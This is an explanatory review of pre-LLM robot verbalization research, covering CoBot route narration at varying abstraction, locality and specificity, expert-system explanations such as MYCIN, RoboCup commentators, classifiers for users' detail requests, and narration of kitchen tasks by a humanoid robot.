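# Robot verbalization and autonomous policy explanation before large language models

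## What it means for a robot to put its behaviour into words

In robot verbalization, a robot converts its own experience into language. A related technique, autonomous policy explanation, describes the rule a robot uses to choose its actions. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the two methods in 2016 and 2017, before large language models. In both, a program composed its text from phrases that people had written in advance.

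When a delivery robot arrives late at an office, the worker who has been waiting asks what held it up. A visitor who walked beside it wants to know how far they came and how fast. The robot's programmer wants the coordinates of every turn and the time of every stop, because one of them may point to a fault. *Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016) describes similar listeners for CoBot, a mobile robot that escorts visitors and carries objects through university buildings. All three answers draw on the same log, the file in which the robot records what it sensed and did. Programmers routinely search such logs, but the worker and the visitor cannot. A single text for all three would include too many coordinates for the worker or too little detail for the programmer.

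### One run, or the rule behind every run

An account of the late delivery draws on a record of that single run. For a mobile robot, the record is mostly a route: the start, the finish, the points where the robot turned, and the length and travel time of each straight stretch between them. The plainest narration in *Verbalization* lists these in order. It begins "I went straight for 8.5 meters and turned left" and continues through stretches of 24.9 and 3.62 metres to the destination.

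The same procedure works on a route that the robot has planned but not yet driven, and the text then amounts to driving directions. Rosenthal and her co-authors do not distinguish between planned and completed routes. The difference matters for the late robot, though, because a plan holds only the expected time for each stretch. The lost minutes appear only in the record of the actual drive.

Someone who shares a corridor with the robot may also have questions that have little to do with today's delivery, such as when it stops for people or asks for help. The answers are rules that cover situations the robot has not met yet, so a log of one run cannot contain them.

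*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system that lets robots explain their behaviour to the people who work alongside them. Hayes and Shah start from the premise that these people and the robot share no common language for plans or justifications. A co-worker who reads the robot's controller (the program or trained network that chooses its actions) may gain no insight into its behaviour, particularly if statistical methods produced the controller, and may not find the parts relevant to the shared job. The system answers general questions, such as when the robot takes a certain action, and targeted ones, such as why it did not take another. Hayes and Shah applied it to controllers built from if-then logic and to controllers produced by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error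 using a numerical reward.

Anyone with the log can check a robot's narration of one run line by line. A general statement about its behaviour, such as "I ask for help at elevators", can be true of every run so far and still be wrong, because the controller may do something else at an elevator the robot has never visited.

### Description and explanation

Selvaraj (2017) separates describing from explaining in *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, a master's thesis from the same Carnegie Mellon group. "I reached here via the Fifth Avenue" is a description, which becomes an explanation when the robot adds that this was the shortest path. In his other example, an autonomous car takes a longer route than usual, and its passenger needs to hear that the short one has heavy traffic.

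By that test the route narrations are descriptions, although the thesis title calls them explanations and Selvaraj often uses the word loosely. If a narration answers the office worker's question by reporting that the robot spent nine minutes on the stretch beside the elevator, she will probably conclude that the elevator was to blame. That is her own inference, because the program had only a place and a duration, with no representation of one event causing another.

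Selvaraj did generate sentences with "because", but they explain how the robot judged its location, not why it drove the way it did. In his example, a neural network classifies a camera image as a place near Room 5, a separate technique finds the image regions that most influenced the classification, and another network names the objects there. The resulting explanation is that the robot is near Room 5 because it sees a chair at the centre, a pot at the top left and so on.

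The difference between describing and explaining applies to general rules as well as to single runs. For example, CoBot cannot press elevator buttons, so it relies on passers-by to do it.

| | Description | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One run | "I waited at the third-floor elevator." | "I waited at the third-floor elevator because nobody was there to press the button." |
| General rule | "I ask for help when I am at an elevator and the door is shut." | "I ask for help at elevators because I cannot press the button." |

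The distinction between describing behaviour and explaining it is somewhat less clear for a general rule. If someone asks why the robot spoke to a stranger, "because I was at an elevator and the door was shut" sounds like an explanation, and for many purposes it is enough. It gives the condition under which the robot acts but not the purpose, which the shortest path supplies in Selvaraj's example. Hayes and Shah accurately call their system's output "policy descriptions", since it mainly gives a listener the conditions.

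### States, policies and templates

Hayes and Shah's method uses three terms from the theory of decision-making. A *state* is a snapshot of everything the controller takes into account, such as the robot's floor and position, whether the elevator door is open, and whether the robot is carrying a parcel. An *action* is something the controller can order next, such as driving forward, waiting, or asking a passer-by for help. A *policy* gives the action to take in each state, written π(s) = a, where s is the state and a the action. For example, one entry in a policy might be to ask for help when the robot is at the elevator on the third floor and the door is shut.

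A *Markov decision process* is the usual mathematical model of the setting where a policy operates. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. If the robot asks for help at the shut door, for example, the door might have a 0.7 probability of being open at the next step and a 0.3 probability of being shut, with a small penalty for every step. A good policy collects a high total reward over time, and reinforcement learning is a way of finding one.

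A policy is hard to put into words because it covers so many states. If a robot works on ten floors with 200 positions each, and a door can be open or shut and a parcel on board or not, there are 8,000 states, and the full policy would be a list of 8,000 lines. An explainer has to find short phrases that cover large groups of states. Hayes and Shah do this with communicable predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on a state that come with wording for each outcome. Narrating a route is easier because one run passes through only a small part of the list.

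Both methods then need a way to turn data into sentences. A *template* is a fixed sentence with slots that a program fills from data. For example, the program can insert 8.5 and "left" into "I went straight for ___ meters and turned ___" to describe a particular corridor. Templates are useful for reporting on a robot because the program fills the slots only from the data, so the text cannot mention a kitchen that is missing from the map.

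The weakness of templates is that somebody has to write the phrases and label the places by hand. Selvaraj concedes that hand labelling does not scale to large or new buildings. He trained a neural network to recognise from a camera image which floor CoBot had reached after an elevator ride, and it made no mistakes on his test images. This removes one label from the manual work, but a sentence can now be wrong because the classifier was wrong, even when the template matches the data.

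### Commentators, direction-givers and expert systems

Mavridis (2014), in *A Review of Verbal and Non-Verbal Human-Robot Interactive Communication*, describes earlier talking robots from the 1990s, including Polly, which gave office tours, and the museum guide RHINO. Visitors could request a tour from Polly by waving a foot, and it then recited phrases that its programmers had fixed in advance. RHINO's descriptions were also fixed. Apart from using a few location names, these robots could not talk about events around them, so they could not have mentioned a late arrival.

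Football commentary programs came closer to putting a robot's behaviour into words. Several groups wrote them to report on matches at RoboCup, a competition in which teams of robots or simulated players play football. *Three RoboCup Simulation League Commentator Systems* (André, Herzog and colleagues, 2000) compares three that turned simulator data into live speech. Rocco, a commentator program described in *Rocco* (Voelz, André and colleagues), received the positions of the ball and players and had to recognise events in them. It recognised a pass when one player had the ball and kicked it, the ball kept moving in a constant direction, and another player then had it, with nobody holding it in between. The program had about 15 such event definitions. The team collected about 300 text fragments from some 12 hours of World Cup qualifying matches in 1997 and made templates such as "?x passes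 the ball to ?y".

*Verbalization* criticises the commentators for not varying the length or depth of their summaries. This is only partly true of Rocco, which varied the length of its remarks with the pace of the match. Its designers had rated every template for wordiness and specificity. Under time pressure, the program penalised long templates and favoured specific ones, and in quiet phases it favoured length as well. Listeners, however, could not ask it to say more or less.

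Much the same holds for the two humanoid robots that Veloso, Armstrong-Crews and colleagues (2008), in *A Team of Humanoid Game Commentators*, placed beside the pitch at RoboCup 2006. (Veloso later co-supervised Selvaraj's thesis.) These robots combined their own view of the ball with the referee's calls and occasional prompts from a human assistant. For each event they drew a remark at random from a library, with a probability proportional to a weight:

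w(t) = (w₀ − n·Δw) · e^(−1/t)

Here w₀ is the remark's initial weight, n the number of times the robots have used it, Δw a fixed deduction per use, and t the time since the last use. The weight is zero immediately after use, so the robots cannot repeat the remark at once. It then recovers over time, but to a lower level after each use. The aim was to keep an audience entertained, and Veloso and colleagues describe the interaction as one-way because the robots processed no sound or image of the spectators. The commentators reported on other players without access to their plans, whereas a robot that narrates its own route has access to its plan.

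Systems that give people directions start from a plan. A satellite navigation program, or a robot at a reception desk, converts a path into instructions and succeeds if the person arrives. *Verbalization* describes these systems as the closest related work, but notes that they used the same wording for every user, whereas people adapt their directions to the listener. A 2014 study of a direction-giving robot had already called for different amounts of detail at different points of a route. Directions also describe a journey that someone else has yet to make, so they contain nothing about what happened on the way.

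Programs that explain their own reasoning go back to expert systems, which reach conclusions by applying rules supplied by human specialists. MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, advised physicians on infections. According to the historical chapter *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, its explanation facility grew out of a debugging command that displayed the rule in use as program code, and the team realised that an English version would help physicians too. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the facility worked. MYCIN's rules used a library of 60 basic functions, each with a template for its English translation, and the program kept a tree of the goals it had pursued and the rules it had tried. If MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY, and the program printed the rule that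 needed the answer, together with the conditions it had already established. Typing WHY again moved up to the goal behind that one. Typing HOW showed where an established fact had come from, which was sometimes an earlier answer by the physician.

Scott and colleagues wanted such a facility to answer, among other questions, why the system failed to make a certain decision, which is close to asking a robot why it did not do something. But MYCIN could answer by translating rules it already had in a uniform format. A neural network controller has no such rules, and even ordinary control code rarely follows one format throughout. MYCIN also had no record of why a rule's conclusion followed from its conditions, which its developers found especially serious for students. A robot's answer has the same gap whenever it consists only of conditions.

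Expert systems were well ahead of robots in letting users adjust the level of detail. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, first published in 1982, note that MYCIN users could set the level of detail by adding a number to WHY, but seldom did. Their own prototype asked users to rate their expertise from 1 to 10. Every concept in a chain of causes had a complexity score, and the program generally mentioned only those between the user's rating and a ceiling two points higher. A user at level 3 who asked how an overactive parathyroid gland leads to kidney stones was told that it raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. The command MORE DETAIL raised the ceiling by two points, which added bone breakdown and calcium in the urine to the explanation.

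In its survey of how programs explain their reasoning, *Verbalization* says that varying the focus of explanations helps users but that "no one implements it". That claim is too strong, because Wallis and Shortliffe had done something very similar 34 years earlier. However, their prototype reasoned about medicine, and its only control was over the depth of an explanation. Rosenthal and her co-authors applied the idea to a robot's own physical experience and let the listener separately set the vocabulary, the number of details and the part of the route to describe.

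## Narrating a route at a chosen level of detail

Rosenthal and her co-authors' program takes a route, a labelled map and a setting for each of the three dimensions, and returns a few sentences in the first person. The group had four CoBots, which carry things in a basket because they have no hands. The robots had driven more than 1,200 kilometres, according to Veloso's workshop talk *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (2017).

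### The map and its labels

The robot's map M consists of a set of points P and a set of edges E. A point p = (x, y, b, z) gives a position x, y on floor z of building b. An edge e = ⟨p₁, p₂, d, t⟩ joins two points and holds the distance d between them and the time t the robot needs to cover it. The map in *Verbalization* covers three buildings connected by bridges. Every floor has its own coordinate system, and the elevators and bridges link the floor maps.

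For each task, a route planner finds a path from a starting point S to a finish point F. It returns the path's straight edges and an ordered list W of the waypoints between them, the only places where the robot turns.

The map described so far contains only numbers, and the researchers added the names by hand. They gave points a room number and a type, such as office, lab, kitchen, bathroom, elevator or stairs, and listed the points that belong to each corridor and bridge. The list for the 7400 corridor, for example, includes offices 7401, 7402 and 7404. A point where two corridors meet can appear on both lists, and a point in an open area may appear on none.

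### Three dimensions and 36 settings

*Abstraction* sets the vocabulary the robot uses to describe its route. At Level 1, the robot uses the coordinates of its map. Level 2 uses angles, distances and travel times, and Level 3 simplifies these to left turns, right turns and straight stretches. Level 4 uses names assigned by hand to rooms, corridors and bridges.

*Locality* sets which part of the route the text covers. The widest level, Global Environment, covers the whole route across all floors and buildings. Region limits the text to one building or one floor. Landmark limits it to the stretch within a fixed distance of one place, such as the kitchen on the eighth floor or Office 4002.

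*Specificity* sets how much detail the narration includes. A General Picture describes the whole route at once, a Summary describes the part on each floor separately, and a Detailed Narrative describes every edge.

A listener's preference is a triple (a, l, s), with one level from each dimension, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 settings. In the 2016 system the preference is simply an input to the program, although the same group soon studied how people ask for a different level in their own words. Selvaraj lists what the text contains for each combination of abstraction and specificity when it covers the whole route:

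| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Picture | Start and finish points | Total distance and time | Total distance and time | First and last landmark |
| Summary (for each floor) | Start and finish points | Distance and time | Distance and angles | First and last landmark |
| Detailed Narrative | Start and finish points of the route, time for each edge | Angle of each turn, distance and time for each edge | Direction of each turn, distance for each edge | All landmarks on the route |

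The plain narration that begins with 8.5 metres and a left turn fits the Level 3 Detailed Narrative. The table's cell for the Level 1 Detailed Narrative has coordinates only for the two ends of the route, even though Rosenthal and her co-authors expect that researchers like themselves could want the exact coordinates of the points where the robot turns. If the program follows the table exactly, no setting lists the coordinates of the turns, which a programmer looking for a fault would probably want first.

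### From route to sentences

The Variable Verbalization algorithm turns the route into text in six steps:

1. The program loads the word list for the chosen abstraction level. The Level 4 list contains the names on the map, while the other lists contain little more than "points", "meters", "left turns" and similar terms.
2. It annotates the route with whatever that vocabulary needs, such as the name of each point at Level 4 or the length of each edge at Level 2.
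3. It cuts the route down to the chosen locality. For a region, it keeps the points whose building and floor match. For a landmark, it keeps the points on the same floor that lie within a set distance. The part that remains gets a new start and finish.
4. It divides this part into segments. A General Picture has one segment from start to finish, a Summary has one for each floor of each building, and a Detailed Narrative uses all the edges.
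5. It picks a template for each segment according to the type of place and fills in the slots. Some templates offer two verbs, and the program draws one at random so that the text is less repetitive.
6. It joins the resulting phrases with "then".

Each segment produces one phrase, so the length of the text depends mostly on the fourth step. Level 4 has five templates: one each for a room, an elevator ride, a corridor or bridge, the start and the finish.

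### One route under two settings

Rosenthal and her co-authors demonstrate the algorithm on a trip from Office 3201, on the third floor of the Gates building, to Office 7416 on the seventh. The robot drives down a corridor and turns right to reach the elevator. On the seventh floor it crosses a bridge, turns left at the kitchen, drives down another corridor and takes the first right.

The first setting is Level 4, Global Environment, Detailed Narrative, which they chose to represent a researcher in their lab. The program labels the points of the route and keeps all of them, since the locality is the whole environment. It then merges neighbouring points that have the same label, which leaves seven segments:

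| Segment | Phrase |
|---|---|
| Office 3201 | "I started from Office 3201" |
| 3200 corridor | "I went through the 3200 corridor" |
| Elevator | "I took the elevator to the seventh floor" |
| Seventh-floor bridge | "I took the 7th floor bridge" |
| Kitchen | "I passed the kitchen" |
| 7400 corridor | "I went through the 7400 corridor" |
| Office 7416 | "I reached Office 7416" |

Because of the merging, a Detailed Narrative at this level has one phrase per name, however many edges the robot drove under that name. A later description of the algorithm, in one of the papers attached to Veloso's talk, probably explains why the kitchen appears but the offices along the 7400 corridor do not. In that description, the program labels straight stretches with the name of their corridor or bridge, and turning points with the name of the nearest room. The robot turned at the kitchen, so the narrative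 names it. But the narrative leaves out the turn itself, so a visitor following it would not know to go left there.

The random choice of verbs causes a small problem in this example. The template for a room allows either "visited" or "passed", which Rosenthal and her co-authors treat as synonyms. A person who hears that the robot visited the kitchen may well conclude that it stopped there, and if the robot is late, she may blame the stop. The wording around a slot can therefore mislead even when the data in the slot is correct.

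The second setting is Level 2, Region (the seventh floor), General Picture. It represents someone who accompanies the robot and wants to know how far they went on that floor. The program annotates the edges with distances, discards everything outside the seventh floor, and treats the rest as one segment. It then totals the metres and seconds and produces a single sentence: "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

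That is about 0.75 metres per second, though the visitor would have to calculate the speed herself. The two texts describe the same route but share almost nothing except the seventh floor. The short one leaves out the rooms and gives the distance and time, which the landmark narration omits.

### Testing the text, without listeners

To validate the program, Rosenthal and her co-authors generated 24 random routes in the Gates building, 12 across several floors and 12 on a single floor. They ran the program on each route under all 36 settings and counted the words and numbers in the 864 resulting narrations.

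Detailed Narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, while Summaries averaged 14 to 21 and General Pictures 10 to 18. The landmark narration to Office 7416 has only 47 words when the program joins its phrases, so many of the random routes probably had more segments than this worked example. Narrowing the locality left fewer segments and therefore fewer words, but word counts still varied with specificity in the same pattern.

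The count of numbers in a narration shows how far the text moves from measurements to names. Most Level 4 narrations contained no numbers, and the exceptions were the Detailed Narratives, which included office numbers. This is a little odd, because a General Picture at Level 4 gives the first and last landmarks, and both have numbers on a trip between two offices.

Rosenthal and her co-authors correctly conclude from these counts that they succeeded in varying the narrations, but this follows almost directly from the design, since a program that writes a phrase for every edge will produce more words than one that writes a phrase for every floor. The counts do not measure whether an office worker understood the short version or whether a researcher found what she needed in the long one. They considered the need for variation well documented and tested only whether the program supplied it.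 In later studies, people listened to or read a robot's account.

The test also used planned routes, and its 864 texts describe what a planner had computed. The paper's full title refers to narrating the robot's experience, though, and Selvaraj writes that the algorithm can analyse log files and live data from the robot.

### How independent the dimensions are

Rosenthal and her co-authors call the three dimensions orthogonal, and the program does accept any combination of their levels. But "orthogonal" usually also implies that changing one setting doesn't affect the other properties of the text, and here the dimensions interfere with one another in several ways.

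The clearest case is the Summary, which has one phrase per floor and is therefore identical to the General Picture on a single-floor route. Rosenthal and her co-authors use this to explain why the two have such similar average lengths. Any difference between the averages must come from the 12 routes that crossed floors, and on those it must be about twice as large as the overall averages suggest. Single-floor routes were also common in practice. In a two-week deployment described in one of the papers attached to Veloso's talk, only 66 of the 140 tasks people requested involved more than one floor.

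The overlap is larger because the program cuts the route to the chosen locality before dividing it into segments. If the listener asks about one floor, only that floor is left to summarize, and the result is again a General Picture. The same happens with a landmark, since the program keeps only points on the landmark's floor. A Summary therefore differs from a General Picture only if the text covers several floors.

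General Pictures also coincide at Levels 2 and 3, where both give the total distance and time. If a region always means a single floor, the 36 settings can produce at most 25 different texts for a route across several floors, apart from the random verbs. For a route on one floor the maximum is 14, because the region is then the same as the whole route. (This count relies on the statement that Summaries and General Pictures are identical on a single floor. According to the table of levels they should still differ slightly at Level 3, where a Summary gives angles and a General Picture gives the time.)

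Abstraction also affects length. Summaries and General Pictures were longer at Level 4 than at Levels 2 and 3, because naming a landmark takes more words than giving a distance and a time. A listener who asks for a short account with everyday names will get a slightly longer text than one who asks for metres at the same specificity, but both texts are so short that the difference hardly matters to the listener.

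Although abstraction is defined as a choice of vocabulary, each level also selects different facts, and this matters more than the change in wording. The Level 4 templates, for example, have no slot for time. An office worker who knows the building by its room names and wants to find out where the robot spent its time has to switch to Level 2, which gives travel times but not room names. She could set the locality to the elevator and ask for the time spent near it, but only if she already suspects that the robot spent its time there.

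### Whether the dimensions suit other robots

Sridharan and Meadows, in *Towards a Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, criticise the dimensions for a different reason, arguing that the methods are hard-coded for moving through a building and do not generalise. Locality selects part of a route, and specificity treats different parts of it at different levels. A summary with one phrase per floor would be useless for one of their own examples, a simulated robot that bakes biscuits.

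They propose three other axes. The first is how finely the robot represents its surroundings, for example as rooms or as small grid cells within the rooms. The second is what the explanation focuses on. A robot that took the longer of two corridors might mention only how crowded each was, or it might add its energy level and its ability to move safely. The third is how comprehensive the explanation is, from the last action of a plan to every action with its preconditions and effects. The route system has no counterpart to the second axis, because its specificity controls how many pieces the program describes, and the program does not give reasons for a choice.

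Their objection applies more to the levels than to the dimensions. In *PlanVerb*, Canal, Krivić and colleagues later used abstraction, locality and specificity for task plans in general, including ones that don't involve driving, but they had to redefine the levels. In their system, locality can select a range of actions or all actions involving a certain object, and a summary merges similar consecutive actions instead of proceeding floor by floor.

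Sridharan and Meadows also object that the dimensions rest on research into situations too unlike a robot narrating its own experience. Rosenthal and her co-authors took the dimensions from earlier research on user preferences, which dealt with software that adapts to its context, a robot that gave people directions, and a robot that learned to interpret commands. The 2016 validation involved no users, so it does not resolve this objection.

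### Names that somebody has to supply

Selvaraj's complaint that hand labelling does not scale applies mainly to Level 4. In a building without labels, a CoBot with a map could still report coordinates, distances in metres and turns. It could not narrate the route using room names, which Rosenthal and her co-authors expected other people in the building to find useful. The listener would also lose part of the locality dimension, since she could not ask what happened near the kitchen if no point on the map were labelled "kitchen".

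Even on a labelled map, points in an open area may belong to no corridor, and the published Level 4 templates have no wording for such a space. This affected the CoBots, which regularly crossed a large atrium on the fourth floor of the Gates building. The program could presumably mention a labelled room nearby, but that would not tell the listener about the atrium. Selvaraj's floor classifier does not help with this.

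### Why the robot was late

Veloso's talk lists questions that people might ask a CoBot. The route program can answer some of them well, using a Detailed Narrative at Level 4 for "Which path did you take?" and a General Picture at Level 2 for "How long did it take to arrive here?" For "What happened by the elevator?" the listener can set the locality to the elevator, but the text will contain only distances, turns or names from that part of the route, not events. No setting covers "Why are you late?", which is also on the list.

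The program treats planned and completed routes alike, so at Level 2 it puts expected and actual travel times in the same slot. The office worker cannot tell from "took 75 seconds" whether the robot measured that time or predicted it. The templates always use the past tense, so a robot that has not yet left its starting point can report how far it travelled. If the program kept the two times separate, it could subtract one from the other and report which stretch took longer than planned.

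The researchers had data on the causes of delay. In the two-week deployment, one CoBot worked on the upper four floors of the building for two hours every weekday. It spent 9 hours and 13 minutes on its 140 tasks, or just under four minutes per task. Veloso and her colleagues divided this time into waiting for help at the start, riding the elevator, driving, waiting behind an obstacle, and waiting for help at the end. A narration program with access to these categories could have given the office worker a useful answer.

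Waiting at the elevator could also take a long time. In a separate comparison, a CoBot that looked for help in nearby offices finished its tasks an average of four minutes faster than one that only waited at the elevator. That saving was about the length of an average task in the deployment. In another version, the robot waited for a set time and then emailed its developers, using a template that it filled in with its location and the situation in which it was stuck. The CoBots could thus already report a delay in words, but the message went to the developers, and the route narrations had no equivalent template.

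Canal and colleagues added the two missing elements, tense and reasons, to their version of the verbalization space. Their program conjugates verbs for the past, present or future, so a listener can tell a plan from a completed action. The space also has a fourth dimension, explanation, with five levels. At the lowest level, the program lists the actions without reasons. At higher levels, it connects an action to a later action it makes possible or to the goal it achieves. These reasons come from the structure of the plan, so they can explain why the robot went to the elevator but would not include a crowd that blocked the corridor on the way.

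In *Why*, Korpan, Epstein and colleagues (2017) tried to supply the reasoning that the route narrations left out. Their program, also called Why, explains single decisions by a robot that navigates without a map. Many of the robot's moves depend on procedures called Advisors, such as Greedy, which favours moves towards the target, and Explorer, which favours unfamiliar places. Each Advisor rates every available move from 0 to 10, and the robot makes the move with the highest total.

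To explain the choice, the program calculates how strongly each Advisor preferred the chosen move to the alternatives:

t = (c − c̄) / σ

Here c is the Advisor's rating of the chosen move, c̄ is the mean of its ratings for all the moves, and σ is their standard deviation. In one example, Greedy rates four moves 0, 1, 1 and 10, and the robot chooses the last. Greedy's t is (10 − 3) / 4.69, or about 1.49, which the program translates as "want". Explorer rates the same move 0, and its t of −0.78 becomes "don't want". A third Advisor, ElbowRoom, favours distance from obstacles. It also rates the chosen move 10, but it rates two of the others 8 and 9, so its t is only 0.71. The program omits Advisors with such weak preferences. The robot's finished explanation is that it moves forward a lot "because I want to get close to our target", although it does not want to go somewhere it has been.

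This explanation draws on the ratings that determined the move, which the CoBot narrations never used. The Why program also needs no names for rooms or corridors. Its ready-made sentence for a robot with no space ahead comes close to what the office worker wanted to hear: "I decided to wait because there's not enough room to move forward." But the program explains one decision at a time, and a trip involves many. To account for a late delivery, someone would still have to find the decisions that added the most time and combine them into an answer.

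## Asking for more or less detail, and narrating other tasks

The route program needs a level for abstraction, locality and specificity before it can write anything. An office worker who wants a shorter account will not ask for "Level 4, Global Environment, General Picture", so the program needs a way to translate her request into these settings. In 2016 Vittorio Perera, with Selvaraj, Rosenthal and Veloso, trained a text classifier to do this, using requests they had collected online.

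### How people phrased their requests

The researchers recruited 100 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants imagined that the robot had just arrived at their office and that they wanted to know how it got there. On each of 12 survey pages, they typed a request for a certain kind of account, in response to a question such as "How would you ask the robot to thoroughly recount its path?" They then read a sample of what the robot might reply and typed a second request for the opposite kind, in this case a briefer account. The survey produced 2,400 sentences.

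The survey pages covered both extremes of each dimension. For abstraction, participants requested an easy-to-read account or one "in terms of what the robot computes". For locality, they asked about the area near the elevator or about every part of the path. The survey never mentioned the three dimensions, but its wording probably influenced the answers, since someone who has just read a word like "thoroughly" may well type it.

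The study shows how people phrase requests that somebody else has chosen for them, but not what they would have wanted to know. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) used videos and written scenarios of household robots to collect 1,893 questions from another 100 participants. These ranged from simple details of what a robot had done to what it would do in a hypothetical situation. None of the six kinds of request in the 2016 survey covers hypothetical situations. Participants asked less often about how a robot would handle difficult scenarios and make sure that it behaved correctly, but they ranked these questions as the most important. Novices also asked different questions from people with more experience of robots.

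### From a request to a setting

The classifier sorts each sentence into one of six categories, one for each extreme of each dimension. Nobody had to label the sentences by hand, because the survey page determined the category. The researchers tried two standard methods, naive Bayes and logistic regression, on simple features such as single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Naive Bayes scores each category with a product of probabilities:

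P(category | sentence) ∝ P(category) · P(word₁ | category) · … · P(wordₙ | category)

Each P(word | category) reflects how often the word occurs in that category's requests. A word such as "briefly" should raise the score for a short account, whereas "robot" probably occurs in all six categories, so it makes little difference. The method's name comes from its assumption that the words in a category occur independently.

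Logistic regression did best on the whole corpus, at 73.37% accuracy. Naive Bayes reached 72.11% with single words and 69% with word pairs, most of which are rare in a corpus of this size. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time, since the survey collected equal numbers of sentences for the six categories. Every method became more accurate as the number of participants grew. The researchers concluded that people's vocabulary was diverse but had converged on a manageable set of keywords with 100 participants.

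The robot needs a value for all three dimensions, but a request's category may not supply them all. In "Please, tell me exactly your experience for your whole path", "exactly" points to a Detailed Narrative and "whole path" to the Global Environment, but nothing indicates a vocabulary, so the robot can default to everyday names. In a follow-up request, it changes one dimension and keeps the other two. However, if each category always means an extreme value on its dimension, a listener can reach only eight of the 36 settings. Someone who hears a General Picture and asks for "a little more detail", as one participant did, would then get a Detailed Narrative of every stretch of the route instead of the Summary, which is the level in between.

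The researchers demonstrate this with a trip from Office 7717 to Office 7501. The user first asks how exactly the robot got there, and the robot lists an office it passed (28 seconds), a corridor (42 seconds) and an open area (28 seconds). When the user asks only about the open area, the classifier detects a change of locality, and the robot names the office and the corridor near that area. The user then asks the robot to rephrase the answer in terms of what it computed. The classifier labels this request as Level 1 abstraction, and the robot gives the coordinates of two consecutive stretches.

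This version fixed several problems with the original program by giving travel times alongside place names, naming an open area, and including in its Level 1 text the point where the two stretches meet. From the first reply, the office worker could at least have seen where the time went. The last request closely follows the survey's wording, so it was easy for the classifier.

Seven people then tried the system, after an introduction to the three dimensions. They read a narration at a random setting and wrote a sentence to move it in a given direction along one dimension. Over 84 exchanges, the classifier chose the intended category 46 times, or 54.76%, well below its accuracy on the survey sentences. The participants also judged whether the new narration met their expectations:

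| | Matched | Almost matched | Did not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 32 | 6 | 8 | 46 |
| Wrong category | 8 | 6 | 24 | 38 |

Some of the errors came from the participants. One participant, who was supposed to shorten the text, wrote "Tell me about your whole path", and was satisfied when the robot extended its account from the elevator to the full route. The researchers put overall success at 64.28%, counting the 46 exchanges with the correct category and eight more in which the category was wrong but the narration matched what the participant expected. But in eight of those 46, the narration did not match. By the participants' judgement alone, 40 of the 84 narrations matched (48%), or 52 (62%) with the near matches.

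The researchers did not consider the errors a problem, because a user can always refine the request. This argument is only partly convincing, since the same classifier has to interpret the correction. A misread request can also change a dimension that the user was happy with, leaving her with two settings to fix.

### Questions about many trips

Some questions concern more than one trip, so an account of a single trip can't answer them at any level of detail. Perera and Veloso (2018), in *Interpretability of a Service Robot*, translate such questions into operations on CoBot's logs, such as finding a maximum, minimum, average or sum, with filters to select the relevant records. For example, "What was the fastest task you have ever executed?" becomes a search for the minimum time over all tasks, and a question about total delivery time in the last three days becomes a sum filtered by task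 type and date.

A parser first marks the phrases that refer to an operation or a filter. The program then looks up each phrase in a knowledge base, where "farthest", for example, stands for a maximum. If a phrase has several possible meanings, the program compares how often each has applied before:

p(meaning) = C(meaning, phrase) / Σ C(any meaning, phrase)

C is the knowledge base's score for a pairing. If the knowledge base has no entry for a phrase, the robot asks the user what it means and stores the answer. Perera and Veloso started with an empty knowledge base and tested the program on 133 questions from 20 people, counting every request for clarification as an error. By the end, the robot made fewer than two errors per seven questions. Its answers also showed how it had computed them, so a user could check what it had counted.

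The office worker could use this to ask how long deliveries to her office usually take and compare the average with today's time. But the program stores the total time and distance for each task, so it could not identify which part of the trip caused the delay.

### A robot in the kitchen

In *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*, Zhu, Perera and colleagues (2017) extended verbalization from driving to handling objects. Their robot, ARMAR-III, has two arms with five-fingered hands on a mobile base. The system takes a user's question and the robot's episodic memory, a chronological record of events, and produces an account of what the robot did in the period the user asked about. Later language-model systems also used episodic memory.

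A monitoring program writes the memory while the robot works. It adds a record when the robot begins a new step of its plan, heads for a new intermediate target, moves a hand, or grasps or releases an object. A grasp record contains only the object and the time. The program logs a grasp when the fingers are closing and the curvature of their joints changes by more than a threshold. As described, this test could also log a grasp when the hand closes just beside the cereal box.

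Zhu and colleagues kept abstraction and specificity but replaced locality with a *semantic* level, which sets the kind of event to narrate. The robot reports whole tasks, such as preparing a salad, at Level 1; the actions in its plan at Level 2; and individual movements of the base and hands at Level 3. A separate filter selects the time and the objects that interest the user. The route program didn't need a semantic level because it only described driving. In a kitchen, though, "I picked up green cup" and a list of hand movements can describe the same few seconds, and someone who asks what happened to the cup probably wants the first.

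Abstraction and specificity apply only at Level 3. Abstraction determines whether the robot gives coordinates, nearby landmarks or a rough direction such as "leftwards". Specificity determines whether it gives only the time taken or also the distance, speed and which hand it used.

To replace coordinates with landmarks, the program needs to know where things are. One map holds fixed furniture and another holds marks such as the centre and corners of the table. A third map tracks objects that the robot can move. For a position, the program chooses the nearest landmark. For the direction of a hand movement, it compares the movement with the line from the hand's starting point to each mark:

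θ = arccos( (r · m) / (|r| |m|) )

Here r is the movement and m is the vector to the mark, both in the plane of the table. The program picks the mark with the smallest angle between r and m. Suppose a hand moves from (4000, 7000) to (3950, 6900), in millimetres. The angle is about 3° for the table corner at (3800, 6540) and about 145° for the table centre at (4300, 7165), so the hand is moving towards the corner.

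The published narrations show how landmarks can mislead. In one sentence, the robot moves its right hand from the table centre to the corner "for a total of 44.345375 mm", but these landmarks are 80 centimetres apart on the robot's map. The hand presumably crossed from the area nearest one landmark into the area nearest the other. The number is probably right, but a listener who relies on the landmarks will imagine a movement 18 times as long.

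A turn of 223.412857 degrees in the same narration is also doubtful. It is the difference between the headings recorded at the start and end of the drive. Those two headings cannot show which way the robot turned, and if it went the shorter way, it turned only about 137 degrees.

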